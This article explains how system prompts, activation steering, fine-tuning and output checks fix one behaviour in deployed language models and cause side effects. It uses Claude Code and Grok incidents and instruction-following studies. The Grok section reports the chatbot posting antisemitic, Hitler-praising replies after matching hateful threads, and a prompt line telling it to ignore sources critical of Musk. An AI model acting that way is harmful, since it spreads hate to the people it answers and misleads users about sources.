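# Fixing One Failing Behaviour in a Deployed AI Model: System Prompts, Targeted Edits and Their Side Effects

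## What does it mean to fix one behaviour in a deployed model?

Fixing one behaviour in a deployed language model means correcting one thing the model does wrong, while people are already using it, without changing anything else it does. Suppose an airline runs a customer-service assistant on a model that it rents from an AI company. The airline has given the assistant twenty standing instructions, such as to answer in the customer's language, quote prices with tax and promise no refunds. The assistant follows all of them except the one that forbids bulleted lists, which the airline's chat window cannot display. The airline has reworded that instruction, moved it to the top and put it in capitals, but the assistant still produces bulleted lists.

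Something similar happened with ChatGPT and the em dash. Users could ask for no em dashes in their custom instructions, a settings field for standing requests, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, the chatbot kept using them. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI advertised as better at following instructions, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the instruction now worked. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out that OpenAI had not changed how ChatGPT writes by default, so each user still had to ask.

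Following nineteen out of twenty instructions is better than some commercial models manage in tests. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models one to twenty instructions at a time, drawn at random from a pool of 22, and counted how many each reply satisfied. When asked for advice with a single instruction, all three models followed it about 96% of the time. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. A carefully written prompt should do better than this, because random draws sometimes combine instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. But Anand and Chattaraj also observe that no error appears when a model drops an instruction, so the airline finds out from its customers.

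A model is deployed once its maker serves it to users. By then, people and programs depend on its current behaviour. Some developers, for example, feed a model's replies into other software that needs them in a precise format, so a fix that stopped the bulleted lists but disrupted that format would not be worth making. The bulleted lists are the target behaviour, the one thing the fix should change. Any other change the fix causes is a side effect, and a side effect that makes something worse is a regression.

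### The system prompt and its authors

The airline's twenty instructions are in a system prompt, a block of text that an application places before the user's message on every request. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes such instructions as constraints and preferences that persist across interactions and take priority over a user's immediate requests. In practice, developers treat them as configuration, keeping the system message fixed while the user message varies. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts embedded in software code, found that 64% had two messages, and that 96% of those pairs were a system message followed by a user message.

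More than one party may write this standing text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, uses "system message" only for text that OpenAI inserts and calls the application developer's text a "developer message". *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that people sometimes call both system prompts. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's take priority over the developer's, and the developer's take priority over the user's. Developers may not know what OpenAI's messages contain, or that they exist. If the airline had built on an OpenAI model, its twentieth instruction might conflict with a higher-priority one that the airline cannot read. It would be worth ruling that out before looking for a deeper fault.

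Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. Its *System prompts* page says that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, which the company revises from time to time. The revisions do not apply to customers who use Claude through the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. The page publishes only one version of the core text, for some chats with web search turned off. When the blogger Simon Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text, Claude said it was in one of several extra blocks, which depend on the features enabled in a session. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what the page says about unpublished versions.

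A system prompt can change a model's behaviour a good deal without changing the model itself. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

The model's weights stay the same between those two settings. Weights are the numbers that training sets and that every request shares. Activations are the numbers the model computes, using the weights, as it processes a particular text, so they differ from text to text. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights to a landscape and the activations to the path an input takes through it. Training reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes where the path begins, and an edit to the activations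 deflects the path along the way.

The model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it, so the vector is always the sum of the token's original representation and what the layers so far have added. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An edit halfway up the stack can therefore change the reply, because all the later layers read the edited vector.

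### Features, with a small example

To edit the vector usefully, someone has to know what its numbers stand for, and single numbers turn out to be poor guides. In one small language model Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They looked for directions instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept or behaviour, and an activation vector is approximately a fixed starting vector (the bias) plus a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength on that text:

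x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, b the bias, each d a direction of length one and each f a strength. Take a vector of only three numbers and a dictionary of four features, all of them invented:

| Part | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | | | (1, 0, 0) |
| "Refund" | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| "Bulleted list" | 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 3, 4) |
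| "Step-by-step explanation" | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| "French text" | 0 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (3, 4, 4) |

The vector (3, 4, 4) means little by itself. The decomposition shows a text about refunds in which a bulleted list is strongly present.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find such a dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a strength for every feature and sets negative strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and sums the results to rebuild the vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the total of the strengths, which pushes the network to rebuild each vector from only a few features (hence "sparse"). Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model and trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. Templeton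 and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. Recent work such as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still starts by treating the residual stream as a sparse sum of concept directions plus some noise.

Steering means changing activations during generation, usually along a chosen direction, to raise or lower a behaviour. In the best-known demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge. The airline would want to turn the "bulleted list" feature down from 5 to 0, which in the example subtracts (0, 3, 4) and leaves (3, 1, 0).

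Side effects arise in this example because the directions for "bulleted list" and "step-by-step explanation" overlap. The edit reduces the vector's reach along the "step-by-step explanation" direction from 4 units to 1, even though it leaves that feature's own strength unchanged. A later layer that reads along this direction receives a much weaker signal, so the assistant might explain a rebooking less clearly. The edit doesn't affect "refund", whose direction is at right angles to it. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral damage as unintended change along the directions of features other than the target, and measures it by the average squared change on vectors first rescaled to length one. Some overlap is unavoidable once a dictionary holds more features than the vector has numbers. For example, four directions cannot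 all be at right angles to one another in three dimensions.

### Four places to act

Ostermann and colleagues compare fixes to the prompt, the activations and the weights. A company that runs an assistant can also act on the finished reply.

An edit to the system prompt changes the text the model reads. It affects every request that includes the prompt, even those where a bulleted list would never have come up. It requires no training, and deleting the line undoes it, but its effect can depend heavily on the wording and order of the text.

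Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights, so turning it off restores the original model. The usual method is to compute a direction for a concept, such as lists, and add a multiple of it to the activations at chosen layers as the model writes. The direction can come from an SAE, or from subtracting the model's average activations on texts without lists from its average on texts with them. The edit affects every request while it is on, unless its designers add a detector that triggers it only in the failing case, which makes it a conditional edit.

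Fine-tuning is further training, for instance on examples of the wanted behaviour. It changes the model's weights, so it affects every request sent to the retrained model. Ostermann and colleagues class full fine-tuning as hard to reverse. A maker who has kept the old weights can restore them, but this also discards anything else the model learned in the same training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the maker can undo it by detaching the add-on.

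An output check examines a model's replies without changing the model. A program reads every finished reply and, if one fails, repairs it, blocks it or asks the model for another. Removing the program undoes the fix. How well this works depends on whether a program can recognise the failure. Bulleted lists are among the easiest failures to detect, while a rude tone or a subtly wrong refund policy would be much harder. Of the 24 instructions that Anand and Chattaraj originally wrote, simple code could verify 22, including word limits and valid JSON (a strict data format). The other two, which asked for an analogy and a counterargument, needed a second language model as judge. Code also makes mistakes. In a human audit of 19 of these checks, 18 matched the human labels every time, and the one that looked for named sources matched them in 80% of cases.

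The airline can rewrite its own prompt and check the output without asking anyone, but the other two depend on what the model's maker allows.

### Success as two measurements

Wherever a fix acts, judging it requires measuring how much it changes the target's failure rate, on requests where the failure can occur, and how much it changes everything else, on all requests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two measurements in its test suite. For efficacy, a language model scores from 0 to 2 how clearly each reply expresses the concept the researchers wanted to induce. For a repair such as the airline's, efficacy would instead be the fall in the failure rate. For side effects, the suite tests fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following, resistance to misuse, social bias and truthfulness. Each side effect is the unmodified model's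 score minus the steered model's score on the same prompts, so a positive difference means damage and a negative one means improvement. The researchers repeat the tests at several strengths if a method has a strength setting, and plot the side effects against the efficacy. The resulting curve shows the efficacy–side-effect trade-off, which is how much unintended change a method causes at each level of success on the target.

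An example with invented numbers shows how the second measurement can overturn the first. Suppose that 10% of the airline's requests could lead to a bulleted list, and that the assistant wrongly uses one in its reply to 30% of those. A fix brings the 30% down to 5%, but it also lowers the quality of the reply on 3% of all requests, perhaps by making explanations harder to follow. For every 100 requests, the fix reduces the number of unwanted lists from 3 to 0.5, removing 2.5 failures, but adds 3 worse replies. A team that tested only on requests likely to trigger a list would report eliminating five-sixths of the failures, although the airline's customers would on balance be slightly worse off.

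That verdict assumes that a forbidden list and a slightly worse reply are equally bad. If an unreadable list harms the airline twice as much as a slightly worse reply, the fix prevents 5 units of harm and adds 3, so it is worth having. The balance also depends on how common the failing situation is. If lists had been possible in 40% of requests, with the same two failure rates, the fix would have removed 10 failures per 100 requests for the same 3 regressions.

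An average can hide regressions. If the fix made 3% of replies worse and another 3% better by the same amount, mean quality would not change. Comparing replies to the same request with and without the fix shows which ones got worse.

Most of the damage in the airline's case is to replies that didn't need the fix. If the fix acted only on the tenth of requests where a list can come up, and still made 3% of those replies worse, it would still remove 2.5 failures per 100 requests but would make 0.3 replies worse instead of 3.

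## When has a system prompt change fixed one behaviour and broken another?

The model reads every line of the system prompt on every request, so nobody can confine a line to the failing tenth of requests in this way. Anthropic, in April 2026, and xAI, in July 2025, published accounts of the damage that prompt text did in their own products. Both traced the harm by line ablation, removing one line of a prompt and rerunning the tests to see what that line does.

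### The length limit in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant. The model works on a user's software through tool calls, which are requests to open a file, run a test or change some code. It reads the result of each call, may write a few words about it, makes the next call, and ends with a final reply. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026), Anthropic explains that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordier than its predecessor. Anthropic saw the extra output as a drawback but believed the wordiness made the model better at hard problems.

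Before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic tried to shorten its output through training, changes to how the product displays the model's thinking, and new instructions in Claude Code's system prompt. One of these instructions limited text between tool calls to 25 words, with no exceptions, and final replies to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression, and Anthropic shipped the instruction with the model on 16 April.

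By then Anthropic was investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. As part of that work, it ran more line ablations on the system prompt, using a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in its 20 April release, four days after shipping it.

Anthropic did not name the evaluation, give a margin of error, or say whether 3% meant percentage points or a share of the score. A drop of that size is hard to tell from chance. If a model solves 70% of 500 tasks, a three-point gap between two prompts can easily be noise, although running both prompts on the same tasks reduces that noise. Running more evaluations also makes it more likely that at least one will show a drop by chance. However, the drop appeared in two models, which supports Anthropic's reading.

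Anthropic wrote the line to correct a habit of Opus 4.7, but Claude Code also applied it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Users of those models had less to gain from the fix but were still exposed to its side effects.

Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so the ablation doesn't show that the limit would be harmful on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 80 with neither of two new instructions, 80 with either one alone, and 77 with both. Removing either instruction from the full prompt restores the 3 points, so a team would blame whichever it removed first. If the team had instead added each instruction separately to the old prompt, it would have found both harmless. Anthropic has not said which other changes contributed, or whether the length limit would have done any harm without them.

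The same report describes two more faults, neither of them in the system prompt. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they preferred more intelligent answers. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it at every later turn, and the model increasingly worked without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

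Both faults had therefore ended before the length limit shipped. The limit cannot explain any complaint from March or early April, and the volume of complaints does not show how much harm it did. The only evidence that it did harm is the one evaluation.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a Reddit user who claimed that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the revert, and who improved the model's output with a script that counteracted them. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person without a controlled comparison, and the script addressed five suspected problems at once, some of which had nothing to do with length.

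### Grok in July 2025

The harm in xAI's case was public within hours. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, replies to users on the social network X who tag it in a post, so its replies depend on what those users write as well as on its system prompt. Musk had accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it stated that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. The statement was accurate, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

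Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI added lines to Grok's published system prompt. One told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. Musk's complaints suggest that these lines were meant to cure the "parroting". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, thought it unclear whether Musk was behind the changes, and dated them instead to Monday 7 July, citing a programmer, Lucas Hansen. The article gives some anecdotal evidence that the lines had an effect. Users complained that Grok had moved to the right, and one cited a reply that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and referred to the conservative Heritage Foundation.

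On Tuesday 8 July Grok called itself "MechaHitler", made insinuations about Jewish surnames, and named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate". Many users were goading it, but some of the Nazi references came unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt that day, NPR reported, but left in the line about media bias, according to eWeek. xAI switched the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time.

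A few days later xAI apologised and blamed different text. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, it said, an update to the code that feeds the bot had accidentally appended a set of old instructions to its prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. There were eleven of them, and most look harmless: reply in the language of the post, avoid stating the obvious, make clear when you are guessing. By ablation the company narrowed the cause to three:

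- a line that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- an instruction to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in the reply
- an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging, without repeating what the post had already said

xAI's explanation was that these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values, and to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already shown. The instruction to match the tone did particular damage, because in a thread of hateful posts it made Grok follow those posts when it should have refused or answered responsibly. Musk had said something similar on 9 July, when he called the bot "too compliant to user prompts". xAI deleted all eleven instructions, reran the system on simulations of the posts and threads that had set it off, and restored the bot.

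This account of the cause comes only from xAI. The company published no figures from its ablations, so outsiders don't know how many posts it tried or how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, also noticed that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of system prompts that xAI had published. This is consistent with xAI's account that the text came from elsewhere in the code, but it means outsiders can't check that account.

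xAI did not mention the "politically incorrect" line from the weekend in its explanation. That line was in the prompt on 8 July together with the appended instructions, until xAI removed it. The timing fits either text as the cause, or the two together, as in Anthropic's qualification about combined changes. To separate their effects, someone would have to replay the same posts with neither text, each alone, and both. xAI may have done this, but it has not said so. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. He said this before xAI published its explanation, and he was drawing on general knowledge of how such models work.

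xAI's claim that the fault lay outside the underlying model has some support. The company said that none of its other services were affected, and Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, notes that people could still use Grok in a private tab while its public account was frozen.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes two problems that Grok's prompt had caused earlier that year. In February users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had added it thinking it would help, and the company withdrew it. In May someone made what xAI called an "unauthorized modification", which directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions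 about baseball, animals and taxes. This is the clearest of the Grok examples of an instruction about one subject changing replies about others.

xAI kept using the system prompt for repairs after the apology. On 15 July, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company described two faults in the newly released Grok 4. When someone asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When someone asked what it thought, it searched for the views of xAI or Musk. To fix both, xAI added a line to the prompt requiring Grok's answers to come from its own independent analysis.

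### A controlled test of five prompts

Neither company released the scores behind its account. Commey (2026) released scores in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, which describes a much smaller experiment that anyone with a desktop computer can repeat. He ran two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three sets of 30 test cases.

In the extraction cases, the model had to return only JSON containing facts from a text, such as the details of an invoice. In the cited-answer cases, it had to answer questions about a supplied passage and include a citation marker and the expected terms. The instruction cases tested such things as the number of bullets, exact wording and refusals. Simple code checked every reply, and a case passed only if the reply met every requirement.

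Each model ran every case under five prompts. The baseline was the task with a minimal system prompt. "Wrapper" added a short instruction-following text to the baseline. "Generic rules" appended general rules to the user's prompt, and "full prompt" used a longer, supposedly improved system prompt. "Compatible guidance" added general advice that explicitly preserved each task's requirements, such as returning only JSON or using only the given sources. The table shows how many cases passed, with totals added for each model.

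| Model and task | Baseline | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full prompt | Compatible guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Llama 3, total of 90 | 39 | 39 | 44 | 68 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
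| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Qwen 2.5, total of 90 | 50 | 48 | 48 | 65 | 69 |

The full prompt fixed extraction. With the baseline prompt, the models usually wrapped their JSON in formatting marks or explanations, or got its structure wrong, so Llama 3 failed every case and Qwen 2.5 passed only four. With the full prompt, Llama 3 passed 28 and Qwen 2.5 passed 30. Commey attributes much of this gain to the weak baseline prompt, so it is a poor guide to how much the full prompt would improve on a carefully written one.

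The generic rules affected Qwen 2.5 very differently, raising its extraction score from 4 to 22 but cutting its cited answers from 26 to 9. Its total fell only from 50 to 48, so a team that looked at the total alone would have concluded that the rules had almost no effect. The full prompt would be more tempting to adopt because it raised Qwen's total by 15, but it also reduced cited answers by 10, which would make it a bad choice for an application whose users rely on the citations.

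The rules also affected the two models differently. Llama 3 passed three more cited-answer cases with the rules than without them. A team that tested the rules on Llama 3 and then deployed them on Qwen 2.5 would have expected a small improvement but seen performance collapse.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 30 cases, 26 passes give a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 95% for the pass rate, and 9 passes give one of about 17% to 48%. These intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain Qwen's fall from 26 to 9. Chance could explain Llama 3's fall from 19 to 16 under the full prompt, where the intervals mostly overlap. It could also explain Qwen's fall from 26 to 21 under the compatible guidance, where they overlap too. That last result would be important if it held up, because it would mean that advice written to respect a task's requirements can still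 weaken a model's compliance with them, but 30 cases are too few to establish it.

The experiment has other limits, most of which Commey acknowledges. Both models are small and ran in compressed versions, and larger commercial models may react differently. Many of the cases came from templates, and each case ran only once per prompt. The checks for citation markers and expected terms do not establish that a passage supports an answer. One person wrote the tasks, prompts and checks, and a better baseline might have reduced or reversed some of the differences. The experiment shows that a general-purpose addition to a prompt can improve results on one task and badly worsen them on another, but it does not estimate how often this happens in commercial products.

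### Where the cases agree and differ

*Prompts are the new legacy code*, an undated post by the cloud hosting company Upsun, gives a more ordinary example. An AI agent that looks for performance problems in software had failed to report one. It had found the problem but discarded it because of a narrow rule that someone had added for an unrelated case and never removed. The post gives no figures for this, and Upsun has a product to promote, but the fault is easy to recognise.

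The harmful text was mostly reasonable by itself. Few people would object to asking a wordy model for shorter replies, or a chatbot to adapt to the tone of a conversation. The damage came in situations the writers had not considered or had not tested well enough. In the two company cases, it also depended on what else was in the model's context, which included other prompt changes for Claude Code and hateful posts for Grok.

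Anthropic's and xAI's testing failed in different ways. Anthropic tested its line for weeks, but its evaluations were too narrow to reveal the loss. xAI said it normally tests Grok's system prompt against the range of people who use X, but the old instructions came in through a code update and probably bypassed those tests. If xAI's account is right, the three lines it blamed were not an attempted fix, and the July 2025 incident was caused by untested text. If the "politically incorrect" line contributed, a fix that went wrong was also part of the cause.

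Upsun also cut about 80% of the prompt for another of its agents, which reviews code. The shorter prompt failed some test cases that the old one had passed. Upsun judged that five of these failures were false alarms, because the old prompt had passed those cases only because of a phrase that happened to match them. It removed the five cases from the test set and then reported no loss of quality. That may well be correct, but the conclusion depends on Upsun's own decision about which failures to count.

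Only Commey measured both the improvement in the target behaviour and the harm elsewhere. Anthropic did not report how much shorter the length limit made Claude Code's replies, and xAI did not report whether Grok relied any less on the press. Their accounts are evidence that prompt text can cause regressions, but it is unknown whether either company got the behaviour it wanted.

The cases differ most in how visible the damage was. Anyone reading Grok's posts on 8 July could see that something had gone wrong, and xAI began to investigate the same morning. A 3% loss on one coding evaluation can't be seen in a single session, because a programmer would have no way to tell a resulting error from the model's ordinary mistakes. The damage from the airline's fix for bulleted lists, slightly worse explanations on 3% of requests, would also be hard to notice.

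## Why does adding one instruction disturb the others?

A limit on message length can make a model write worse code, and a few general rules made Qwen 2.5 lose its citations in Commey's test. The causes are not obvious. Researchers and developers have suggested several, some supported by experiments and others still guesses, and a single instruction may do harm in more than one way.

### Rules that are right most of the time

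The simplest cause is that the model reads an instruction even when it doesn't apply. Each time, the model has to judge whether the instruction is relevant, and sometimes it will judge wrongly. This risk follows from how system prompts work, but the harm varies from one instruction to another.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said her team had reviewed the tool's system prompt and found a few instructions that were right in about 90% of cases and wrong in the rest. One required the model to verify every change to the front end, the part of a program that users see. That helps with a new page but wastes time when someone wants a quick correction to one word. The team's new wording explains why testing through the interface matters and limits the instruction to run the app to larger changes.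 Wu still wasn't satisfied, because "larger" is vague and small changes sometimes need testing too. Her 90% is a rough figure, and she didn't say how much harm the instructions did.

### The arithmetic of following everything

Even instructions that don't affect one another are hard to satisfy all at once. Suppose the airline's assistant follows each of its 20 instructions on 98% of requests, and that failures are independent, so breaking one instruction doesn't change the chance of breaking another. Then about 67% of replies (0.98²⁰) follow all 20. If the assistant follows each instruction 96% of the time, that share falls to about 44% (0.96²⁰). For 95% of replies to follow all 20, it would need to follow each instruction about 99.7% of the time.

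A 21st instruction, also followed 98% of the time, lowers the share of fully compliant replies from 66.8% to 65.4%, even if compliance with the other 20 doesn't change. If the new instruction also reduces compliance with each of the others from 98% to 97.5%, the share falls to 59%. Few teams run enough tests to notice a half-point drop on any one instruction, but together these drops lower the share far more than the new instruction's own failures do.

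Experiments show something similar. In the preprint *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay and checked every rule with code. Five rules were always present, including an exact closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 5. Its last two columns are calculations that assume rules fail independently. One gives the rate per rule that would produce the observed result, and the other gives the result expected if that rate had stayed the same as with ten rules.

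| Rules | Replies that followed all | Implied rate per rule | Expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% | 88% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | – | 60% |

The implied rate falls as the list grows, even though the average rule gets easier. The average rule gets easier because the five fixed rules are the hardest, and they make up half of the shortest list but only an eighth of the list of 40. With 80 rules, the other four models also followed every rule in fewer than 2% of replies.

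Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found the same decline with much shorter lists. She gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints on a short text, drawn from 36 types, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a letter to avoid. Code did all the checking. Averaged over the models, the rate at which they satisfied any one constraint fitted a simple formula, where k is the number of constraints:

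rate = 72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added constraint cut the rate of meeting all the constraints together to about 92% of its previous value. With eight constraints, that rate was 41%.

To test whether constraints fail independently, she also measured how strongly failing one went with failing the other for each pair, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together. The average was 0.067. The few pairs near 0.5 depended on the same feature of the text, so a reply with the wrong number of sentences failed every constraint that involved counting sentences. If two constraints competed, satisfying one would tend to go with failing the other, and the value would be negative. She reports only one negative value, barely below zero. In her data, then, adding a constraint makes all the others a little less reliable but seldom affects one much more than the rest.

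Multiplying the rates can still give an estimate that is too low or too high. It can be too low when some requests are harder than others. If the airline's assistant followed every instruction on half of all requests and 96% of them on the other half, its average would still be 98%, but 72% of replies would follow all 20, not the 67% that multiplication predicts. The same effect is much larger in Vasileva's results. Multiplying eight rates of 41% predicts that fewer than one reply in a thousand will satisfy all eight constraints, but 5.7% did, partly because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones. The estimate can be too high when instructions contradict each other. If a model follows each of two contradictory instructions half the time, multiplication predicts that a quarter of replies will follow both, when none can.

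The number of instructions is still a useful rough guide. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), a statistical model that knew only this number predicted, with an error of about 10%, how often language models would follow all their instructions, even for combinations it had not seen before. The choice of grading method can change the measured success rate by more than that error. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that, in the same experiments, success with ten instructions was 66% when a language model graded the replies and 21% when code did. A team that relies on a language model for grading could therefore miss most of the failures.

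### Is it the number itself?

Adding instructions can cause failures even when none of them conflict, at least in GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. In his own experiment, Kutomanov gave it a meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. Such rules cannot contradict each other, so the decline could not have come from longer lists having more chances for contradiction. In 642,430 replacements, the model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only about half as many when the words to be replaced filled the text as densely as possible.

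Giving a model more things to track can hurt its accuracy even when the prompt gets no longer. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which a model read a stream of updates to several values and had to report the latest value of each. With the length of the text held fixed, Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right with two values to track and less than 5% right with 46.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on IFScale, the best-known test of instruction load. Each model had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words, and code counted how many appeared. With 100 words, Claude Sonnet 4 included 94% and GPT-4o 49%. With 500, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 69%. The best reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stayed close to perfect up to about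 150 words and then declined. Other models declined steadily from the start, and some, including GPT-4o, dropped sharply and then levelled off.

A common explanation is that instructions compete for attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes each new one. Attention weights add up to one, so more weight on one part of the prompt leaves less for the rest. Kutomanov reports two findings that fit this explanation. Gong and Zhang trained small models on a memory task and found that attention became more spread out as the models had more to remember. In the MMMT-IF test, models had to keep to requirements scattered through a long conversation, and repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share they followed by 22 points. The models were evidently able to follow the requirements but had some difficulty finding them. Neither result shows that a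 new line in a commercial model's system prompt takes attention away from the existing ones, so that part of the explanation is conjecture.

The airline moved its ban on lists to the top of the prompt, but with only 20 instructions it should expect little from reordering them. Position might matter if attention were the bottleneck, and in IFScale, models did begin to favour earlier instructions as the load grew. At 100 words, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was more than three times as high for the last third of the list as for the first. The bias was strongest with 150 to 200 instructions, weak in very long lists, where models failed throughout, and almost absent in short ones. Vasileva also found practically no effect of position when she shuffled her lists of up to twelve constraints.

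Moving the whole list also has unpredictable effects. When Eliav put 160 rules in the user's message instead of the system prompt, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, fell by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and showed no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Conflicts that nobody foresaw

Some instructions are compatible on most requests but conflict on a few. Suppose another of the airline's lines asks the assistant to present alternative flights so that customers can compare them at a glance. One alternative fits in a sentence, but six would naturally go in a list, which the other line forbids. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, include conflicting instructions among the recurring faults in prompts. They write that a model may follow one instruction and ignore the other, or give a confused mixture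 of both. They compiled their list from published research and companies' guidance and did not run an experiment.

Vasileva's test gives an idea of how fast outright contradictions accumulate. Her program drew constraints at random and discarded any combination that no text could satisfy. It discarded about 32% of combinations of four constraints and 98% of those of twelve. Her constraints, which included exact word counts and forbidden letters, clash far more often than an airline's instructions would, but the number of pairs that could clash grows the same way for any prompt. Twenty instructions form 190 pairs, and a 21st adds 20 more.

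She also gave the models 444 combinations of constraints that were impossible to satisfy together, to see which constraint they would drop. When a ban on a letter conflicted with a requirement to use a word containing it, models included the word 73% of the time and never kept to the ban. They kept to a ban on digits 91% of the time when it conflicted with a requirement for numbers adding up to a given total, and never produced the total. A new instruction can therefore completely disable an old one when the two conflict, while both work normally the rest of the time.

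The effect of milder conflicts is harder to show. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call two instructions a soft conflict if following both is difficult but possible, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. They tested instructions in pairs, counted how often a model failed at least one of the two, and combined the counts into a conflict score for each list. The average score rose from 0.24 for lists of two instructions to 2.03 for lists of ten, and models complied less with lists that had higher scores. They conclude that conflict is part of the reason compliance falls.

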